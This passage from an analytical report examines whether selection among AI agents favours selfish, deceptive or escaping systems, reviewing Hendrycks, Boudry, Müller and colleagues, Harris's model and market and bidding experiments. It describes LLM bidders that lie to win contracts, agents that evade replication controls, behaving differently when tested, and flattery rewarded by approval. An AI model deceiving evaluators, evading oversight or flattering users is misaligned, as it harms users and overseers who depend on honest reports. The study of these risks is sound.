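With the same number of tokens, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that solutions to this problem can be improved in many successive steps, so editing a good one continues to help. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good as an edit.

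These margins probably understate evolution's lead over independent sampling in long runs. Independent sampling had nearly levelled off, and the final doubling of samples improved its best score by 0% to 3.6%. Evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped, which was after only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. The pattern also depends on the LLM. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same split on the two mathematical tasks, but a third model gave leads of different sizes on the other tasks.

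Percentage gains can be misleading because their value depends on the problem. AlphaEvolve improved the bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem by less than a thousandth of 1%, and that counted as a new result. In circle packing, a 4% lead could separate a mediocre arrangement from a record. A company that schedules database transactions has to decide whether a 2% gain is worth the cost of the search. A single set of 40 evolutionary runs used between 108 and 309 million tokens. It seems sensible to try independent sampling first and switch to evolution if edits keep improving the result.

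### What evolved agents pursue

Besides circuits, antennas and programs that do a task, evolution can produce agents that learn or make choices, and it can shape what those agents seek. An engineer can write a goal into an agent, for example by programming a robot to maximise the food it collects, whereas selection can only favour drives (inherited tendencies to seek or avoid something) that accompanied success among the agent's ancestors.

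Suppose food has always been next to red objects. Agents that approach red objects eat as well as agents that approach food, and if red is easier to detect, they may eat better. The drive to approach red will then spread. If the food later moves to blue objects, their descendants will keep approaching red ones and starve.

Ackley and Littman (1991), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, let drives evolve in a simulated world with food and predators but no fitness function. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One rated the agent's situation and stayed the same for life. The other chose actions, and the agent learned by adjusting it towards actions that led to highly rated situations. Agents did not pass on what they had learned. Populations with both evolution and learning generally survived longer than populations with only one, so inherited ratings can be useful even though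 nobody designed them.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated an agent's reward from its fitness in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They tried many reward functions on learning agents and looked for the one that led to the highest fitness, which depended on how much the agent ate over its life. In one world the food was in boxes, and the best reward functions rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. This was true even when the boxes were empty for the first half of an agent's life, because an agent rewarded for opening boxes had already learned how to do it when food appeared. An agent that could foresee all of this would need a reward only for eating, but the additional reward helps real learners because their time and foresight are limited.

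Some people infer from such results that trained AI systems will also acquire drives that merely accompanied success in training. The main objection is that training acts on behaviour much more directly than evolution does. Genes build a brain, which then learns for years from its own internal rewards, and selection acts only on how many offspring result. A developer can score every answer and use gradients to adjust every weight that contributed to it. On this view, training resembles an animal's learning during its life, with the developer supplying the rewards, much more than it resembles the evolution of the animal's internal rewards.

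That is a good reason to doubt detailed analogies, such as the idea that AI systems will develop particular animal drives. But more direct feedback still doesn't determine which drive produced a success. If red objects and food always appear together in training, approaching either earns the same reward, and the gradient can strengthen whichever is easier to learn. Sober's red, round marbles illustrate the same problem. The experiments therefore support the view that a success criterion can leave an agent's drives undetermined, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens in trained systems or which drives result. Unlike natural evolution, developers who suspect the problem can add training cases with red objects and no food.

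### Blind, learned and planned variation

Engineering and evolution both involve trying variants and keeping what works, but they differ in how much the variants are directed before selection acts on them. The contrast is clearest when variation is blind, as with the bit flips in Tierra. It is less clear in AlphaEvolve, where variants come from an LLM that has learned from human code, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents modify their own programs.

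Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three degrees of direction in a mathematical model. In each generation, the environment is in one of two states, and the first has probability p. Each individual chooses the first of two actions with probability f, and only those whose action suits the state have offspring. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time the other state occurred. The fastest long-run growth comes from matching the probabilities, f = p, and any other choice costs a lineage

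p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in growth per generation.

In their main example, p suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour, f = 0.6, and the rest still have f = 0.4. They then calculate how long it takes to eliminate 99% of the lost growth:

| Type of evolution | How the majority changes | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It doesn't change, and the better lineage replaces it | 145 |
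| Lamarckian | Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and offspring inherit the result | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | The agent first tries a variant that closes up to half of the gap, then learns | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, but the agent keeps the best of ten variants | 3.9 |

The Darwinian case is slow because the better lineage is rare and gains only about 8% on the majority per generation, so it needs about 114 generations to make up half of the population. Under Lamarckian evolution, the majority can improve without being replaced. An agent that directs its own evolution also decides how many variants to try. If trying a variant uses resources, the agent should try more of them when it learns slowly or when each variant can achieve a lot.

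The ranking partly follows from the assumptions. In the model, learning and self-made variants always move behaviour in the right direction, whereas coding agents often make harmful changes. The Darwinian population has no mutation, so it cannot adapt unless a member already has the right behaviour. In this example, Lamarckian evolution also ranks above Darwinian evolution in the long run only if learning closes at least about 8% of the gap per generation. The figures are best read as an illustration of how much direction could help if it is reliable.

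Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, one that steers the agents towards f = 0.5 when 0.6 is right. The agents' scores from the evaluator improve exactly as fast as before, but their real loss falls by about three quarters and then stops falling. Trying more variants only gets them to the wrong behaviour sooner. The rare lineage with f = 0.6 still eventually wins, because reproduction in the model depends on real outcomes and not on the evaluator. But its advantage is now only about 2% per generation, so it would take more than 400 generations to make up half of the population. A developer who decides what to keep using only the evaluator's scores would not get even this slow correction.

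## Selection among AI agents

Commercial AI agents can multiply or disappear like the evolving populations in the earlier sections, but outside an experimenter's program. Users keep some agents and drop others, and developers base new agents on the ones that did well. Researchers disagree about whether this process will favour agents that serve people or agents that are merely good at spreading.

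### The argument that selection favours selfish AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish. By selfish he means behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. It requires no intention, just as a parasite needs none to hijack its host. The argument has three premises:

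1. AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between states will weaken human control, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the circumstances that favour altruism in animals and people will not hold between AIs and people.

The conditions for evolution are easy to meet. Hendrycks expects many different agents because armies, companies and private users need different things, and he counts any copying, customising or imitation of earlier agents as inheritance. Evolution can occur under these conditions and still be weak, because the response to selection depends on heritability. In the breeder's equation, a heritability of 0.1 gives a tenth of the response that full heritability would give under the same selection. A company that trains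 each new model largely from scratch may pass on little of what made the last one successful.

Hendrycks describes the loss of control as gradual. A company checks its agent's work, finds no errors for months and drops the checks to save money. Its rivals do the same or fall behind. Some companies also loosen their agents' constraints, for example from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". He expects the looser agent to do better because it has all the stricter one's options and more.

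Whether an illegal shortcut is profitable depends on enforcement. Suppose it earns one extra task's profit if undetected and costs 20 tasks' profit if detected. It then pays on average only if the chance of detection is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition his argument depends on.

He also expects AIs to evolve quickly, since they could go through many generations in minutes. But each round of selection requires testing the agents as well as copying them. If companies take a month to find out which agent earned more, they can select only twelve times a year, however fast they can copy the agents.

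The premise about selfishness rests on biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because lions that spared them would have fewer cubs of their own. Biologists explain much of the altruism they find by kinship or repayment. Hendrycks points out that selfish people still depend on other people, whereas AIs eventually might not, and would then have less reason to repay us. Kinship could favour cooperation among copies of one agent, which are as closely related as anything can be, but the copies have no such relation to their users.

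The word "selfish" is too broad here. Hendrycks says that an AI often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and puts someone out of work. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, add the case of an AI that helps people build more intelligent and less interpretable AIs. By this standard, an honest accounting program that replaces a bookkeeper is selfish. Selection will favour AIs that are selfish in this sense almost by definition, but it will favour deceptive or power-seeking AIs only if deception and power help them spread.

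His own example of evolution outside biology suggests this is not guaranteed. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer an advantage by preventing users from removing it. People still abandoned it because it was slow, unstable and insecure, and Google's Chrome spread because it worked better for them.

### The domestication reply

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but deny that this makes selfish AIs likely. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree, and argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents gain more control over it. People with foresight choose which AI systems to copy, so Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison than evolution in the wild. Developers and customers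 can select for docility and obedience, in which case even fierce market competition need not favour selfish traits. They do agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

Their reply covers human direction of both variation and selection, and neither is a complete safeguard. Exploits still spread in LLM-guided evolution, even though people can direct the variation. People can direct selection only towards qualities they can observe. A dairy farmer can select for milk yield by weighing the milk, but when Sims tried to select for walking, he got towers that fell over.

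A market also has no single breeder. Each customer picks the agent that suits her, and nobody chooses the resulting population. Domestication probably works best when one developer selects for something she can measure well, and worst when many buyers choose based on price and impression.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes two ways in which AI could evolve. PNAS published it on 20 April 2026, according to Qubit's *Szathmáry Eörs* (2026). In the breeder scenario, according to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, developers define success, pick the best variants and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a criterion, and variants do better if they persist, take resources or evade constraints. These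 are, respectively, imposed and emergent selection applied to AI. Existing systems that evolve prompts, such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, belong to the breeder scenario.

The researchers do not think that breeding AI agents is safe. Farmers select for larger fruit, more milk or a calmer temperament, which don't usually help an organism escape from the farm, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape human control. Magyar Nemzet's *Magyar kutatók szerint hamarosan megjelenhet az evolúcióra képes mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) likewise reports that breeding made animals easier to manage, but that selecting AI for intelligence may make it better at deceiving people and escaping control.

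If selecting AI agents for ability also made them better at evading supervision, that would be a correlated response, like the robots' power use rising with distance. The analogy with livestock doesn't show how strongly the two traits are correlated. Breeders of AI agents could also select for obedience, if they can measure it in systems that may behave differently when tested.

The three researchers also expect problems well before AI matches human abilities. Magyar Nemzet notes that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. But nobody bred the virus, so, like Tierra's parasites, it is an example of what an ecosystem can produce rather than what a breeder would overlook.

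The researchers also warn that imperfect limits on self-replication select for agents that can get around them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an agent are running, and 100 of them can evade a control that deletes 99.9% of the rest in each round. Without any new copying, the evaders' share rises from 0.01% to 9% after one round and 99% after two. The control has also cut the population from a million to about 101, which is very useful if someone can find those 101 before they multiply. Qubit reports that the researchers want regulation to keep self-replication entirely under human control.

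### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry answered with a comment in PNAS in July 2026, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report in *Reply to Boudry* that he agrees uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but considers their view of how close it is "overstated". He also suggests that deception in AI systems comes from training, not evolution.

The dispute is narrower than the titles suggest:

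| Claim | Hendrycks | Müller and colleagues | Boudry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can meet the minimal conditions for selection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupervised competition among self-copying AIs would be dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human choice of which systems to copy will keep selfish traits in check | No, because competition erodes oversight | No, because tests miss rare failures and ability erodes control | Largely yes |
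| The danger is close | Expects control to erode as AIs take over more work | Close enough to regulate now | Overstated |

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI can judge only behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Their point holds even for a perfectly honest system. A disastrous failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would probably not show up in a test of 10,000 tasks, but it would occur about 100 times in ten million tasks of ordinary use.

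They also say that deception is dangerous whether it evolved or came from training, because an AI could use the leverage it gives over people to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. On timing, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this ability is not yet a result of evolution. Besides copying, an ecosystem needs inherited differences that affect which copies survive.

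The rest of the reply is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues quote the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. They go further than the declaration when they say that society must plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, and a reader can accept the first rule without the second. They also find it alarming that Hendrycks's intuition and their own converge, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their argument about breeding draws on his.

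### A model of AIs that design their successors

Boudry's main premise is that people control which systems reproduce. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, accepts this premise and asks what happens if AIs design their own successors, as the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine partly do. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and this allocation is the program's fitness, f. They don't decide what the programs design. If Q_nm is the probability that program m designs program n, the amount of n in the next generation is

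amount of n = Σ_m Q_nm × f_m × amount of m

Programs form an endless branching tree, and evolution never returns to an earlier program. This is very different from DNA mutation, which is small, random and roughly reversible.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because each program might design a slightly less fit one until fitness reaches zero. Hendrycks cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, which links the speed of adaptation to the amount of variation, but Harris shows that the theorem guarantees rising fitness only when offspring match their parents. A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation. A program with fitness 3 whose descendants all have fitness 1 has an exponent of 1. It loses to a program with fitness 2 whose descendants also have fitness 2, because after two generations the first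 line has grown threefold and the second fourfold.

Harris then also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Under these assumptions, average fitness converges to f*, the highest value the tree can reach.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose f* is 10 and η is 0.1. The group of locked programs with fitness above 9.5 grows more than 9.5-fold per generation. Programs with fitness of 9.5 or less grow more slowly. Unlocked programs with fitness 10 do too, because at least a tenth of their successors fall in the locked group, so the number outside it grows at most 9-fold. The locked group therefore comes to dominate the population, and the same reasoning works for any threshold closer to 10.

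To study deception, Harris splits fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

f_C is the part of a program's fitness that comes from real capability, and f_D is the part that comes from misleading the people who allocate resources. He assumes the two parts evolve independently. Since total fitness converges to its maximum, each part must converge to its own, so evolution produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

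The size of the reward for deception affects only how fast deceptive programs spread. Suppose that capability earns a reward of 10, deception adds 2, and one program in 1,000 is deceptive at first. Deceptive programs then gain 20% on the others each generation and make up half of the population after about 38 generations. If deception adds only 0.1, reaching half takes about 694 generations.

Much of this changes if the assumptions fail:

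- **No locked copies.** Fitness may fall or fluctuate, so the model no longer guarantees capability or deception. Developers who keep running copies of old versions come close to meeting this assumption, though.
- **No upper limit on fitness.** Programs with very low fitness can keep appearing in large numbers, even while average fitness reaches ever higher values.
- **A trade-off between capability and deception.** If the best available combinations are 10 + 0, 9 + 2 and 6 + 3, the middle one wins, with some deception and slightly less capability.
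- **Effective detection.** If deception costs a program more resources than it gains, selection works against it.

The last two cases follow from the formula, but Harris does not prove them. He warns that even when fitness converges, the result may not be good for people. A high average does not prevent a catastrophe if a single bad program can cause one. His model leaves out communication between AIs, merging of code, and any response by the AIs to what people or other AIs do.

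In this model, human control of reproduction prevents deception only if the people in control aren't fooled by it. Harris suggests allocating resources by automated, objective tests, which would remove selection for deceiving human evaluators, although programs could still exploit the tests. This may help less than it seems to, because Ofria's test in Avida was fully automated and still selected for programs that behaved differently when tested.

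### A simulated market

The first direct test of selection on LLM agents in a market is small and very simple. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. Every agent used the same LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that an LLM receives before a question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, and every round went as follows:

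1. All agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units for any answer.
2. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, errors were free, but each token the agent wrote cost 1 unit.
3. Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt and left the population.
4. To fill each gap, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Sonnet rewrite its prompt with variation, and gave the result to a new agent.

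In a neutral condition without payments, two random agents left each round and the program picked parents at random. Each condition had ten runs, for a total of 15,000 answers and 1,751 prompts. The agents had no access to the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned their behaviour around the market.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
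|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The token market selected for short answers, and accuracy collapsed because the LLM calculates better when it writes out its working. Across all agents, the correlation between accuracy and token count was 0.82. Evolved prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market read "You are a silent calculator".

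In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without selection. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that Sonnet's rewrites tend to make prompts more elaborate. In the Price equation, such a tendency belongs to the second term, the difference between offspring and their parents. About half of the rise in the accuracy market might therefore have happened without selection, and final token use there was not significantly above the neutral level. In the token market, selection worked against this tendency and accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral level, so this harmful result is better supported than the gain in the accuracy market.

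Selection was also much harsher in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, the entire final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Selection was still going on when the runs ended. The average agent in the last round earned 100 units and spent 160, so it was heading for bankruptcy.

Pilgrim and colleagues say that the quick, useless agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish AIs, although no agent pursued its own interest. The experiment shows that selection can spread a harmful trait that nobody rewarded. But the buyers in this market paid for any answer, right or wrong, whereas real customers who check the sums would leave. Boudry could fairly say that such customers would be acting as breeders.

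The experimenters did not test a market that prices both tokens and errors, but their averages allow a rough estimate of the error price at which accuracy becomes the cheaper strategy. The accurate agents used 283 more tokens per answer and made 84 percentage points fewer errors. At 1 unit per token, accuracy is cheaper when an error costs more than 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units. Selection for good answers may then depend on how often buyers notice a bad one and how much it costs the seller.

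The experiment used one LLM and one kind of arithmetic, and the researchers adjusted the mutation prompt, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. Agents inherited only a prompt and never traded or communicated. This is imposed selection in this report's terms, because the program ranked agents by profit and copied from the top five. Pilgrim and colleagues compare it to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The experiment shows what a payment rule can select for, but not that selection would emerge by itself in a real market.

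### Bidders that revise themselves

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does not test whether deception evolves, though it seems to show that it does. In the study, two LLM agents compete for a contract, each with a private profile of its true abilities, costs and limits. A client, played by GPT-4o, picks a winner based only on what the bidders say. A second GPT-4o, the auditor, also sees the private profiles and counts false claims. The researchers used 50 bidding scenarios and six LLMs, with three runs for each model and type of guidance.

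After a session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. These are the results when the researchers had not said whether deception was allowed:

| Model | Bids won, before and after | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with deceptive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% | 52% to 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% | 40% to 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% | 44% to 56% |
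| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% | 64% to 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% | 54% to 70% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rival strategies cannot displace once a population has adopted it. Their design can't show that, because each agent revised itself only once, and no agent left descendants or was replaced by a more successful one. The study therefore tests how agents adapt under competition, which is closer to learning within a lifetime than to selection within a population.

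At least 84% of sessions already contained a falsehood before any revision, so deception did not emerge during the experiment. On average, the share of bids won rose from about 6% to 37%, while the share of sessions with a falsehood rose only from 88% to 94%. The agents may have learned to lie more convincingly or to write better bids in other ways. Some openly chose deception in their written reflections. Gemini did so in 80% of turns when it had no guidance about honesty.

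The researchers also told some agents to favour honesty and others to favour deception. They report that deceptive strategies carried over better to nine new scenarios, where Qwen won every bid with deceptive guidance and 67% with honest guidance, a difference of about three scenarios. Honest guidance didn't make agents honest. Gemini won all its bids in one comparison with that guidance, but it and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for unguided agents. Ying and colleagues describe the increase as greater rhetorical intensity, but by their own definition the figure counts deceptive claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well an honest bidder would do.

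It does suggest a possible source of the variation. If an agent can invent a deceptive strategy after losing one bid, selection in a real market would not depend on a chance mutation to produce one. A client that sees only the bids would then reward the deception, as in Harris's formula.

### What users and markets select for now

Buyers select for usefulness, and Hendrycks expects accurate, efficient and adaptable agents to spread. Buyers also select for low cost. Since most commercial systems charge for tokens or limit them, Pilgrim and colleagues expect pressure towards shorter outputs, sometimes of lower quality. They think poor agents are less likely to succeed where someone verifies the work, but in many fields nobody verifies it.

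Another criterion is human approval, which can favour flattery. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research in which optimising LLMs for human approval made them agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They also cite El and Zou, who found that agents trained to compete for an audience's approval behaved more harmfully. Both results come from training, so they show that approval can reward these traits, but not that users' choices have already spread them.

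A simple formula shows how approval and usefulness could pull apart. Suppose that users check a share v of answers and judge those by accuracy, and judge the rest by how agreeable they are:

satisfaction = v × accuracy + (1 − v) × agreeableness

In a hypothetical example, a frank assistant scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for agreeableness, and a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If users judge the answers they check by accuracy and the rest by agreeableness, they will prefer the flattering assistant unless they check more than 75% of answers. The same users could therefore select for accuracy in programming, where they can run the code, and for flattery in personal advice, where they can check very little.

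### What would tell the two sides apart

Both sides predict that useful agents will spread, so their success can't show which side is right. A trait that customers say they reject, such as endorsing users' mistakes, would be more informative. Researchers could measure whether agents that do this more often also gain more users and successors. The Price equation expresses this relationship as the covariance between the trait and the number of copies. A positive covariance would count against the domestication reply, and a negative one would support it.

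Such a correlation could arise because flattering agents are also cheaper or more capable. A company could isolate the effect of flattery by giving random groups of users the same agent with more or less flattery, as an experimenter could change only the leg swing of controller C. To address Boudry's point that deception comes from training, researchers could keep the model fixed, vary only the choice of copies, and add a neutral condition like the one in the simulated market.

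Evidence of an ecosystem would be a line of agents that keeps copying itself after people have tried to stop it, and whose inherited changes affect which copies survive. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will find it hard to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable thresholds. They want regulators to assess the whole system around a model to determine when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls on replication.

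Developers could also test the claim about breeding for intelligence directly by breeding two populations of agents for many generations, one for ability alone and the other for both ability and obedience. They would measure obedience in both with a hidden audit that never affects selection. If obedience falls only in the first population, breeders can keep control as long as they select for obedience. If it falls in both as ability rises, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right that breeding for cognitive ability differs from breeding for milk.
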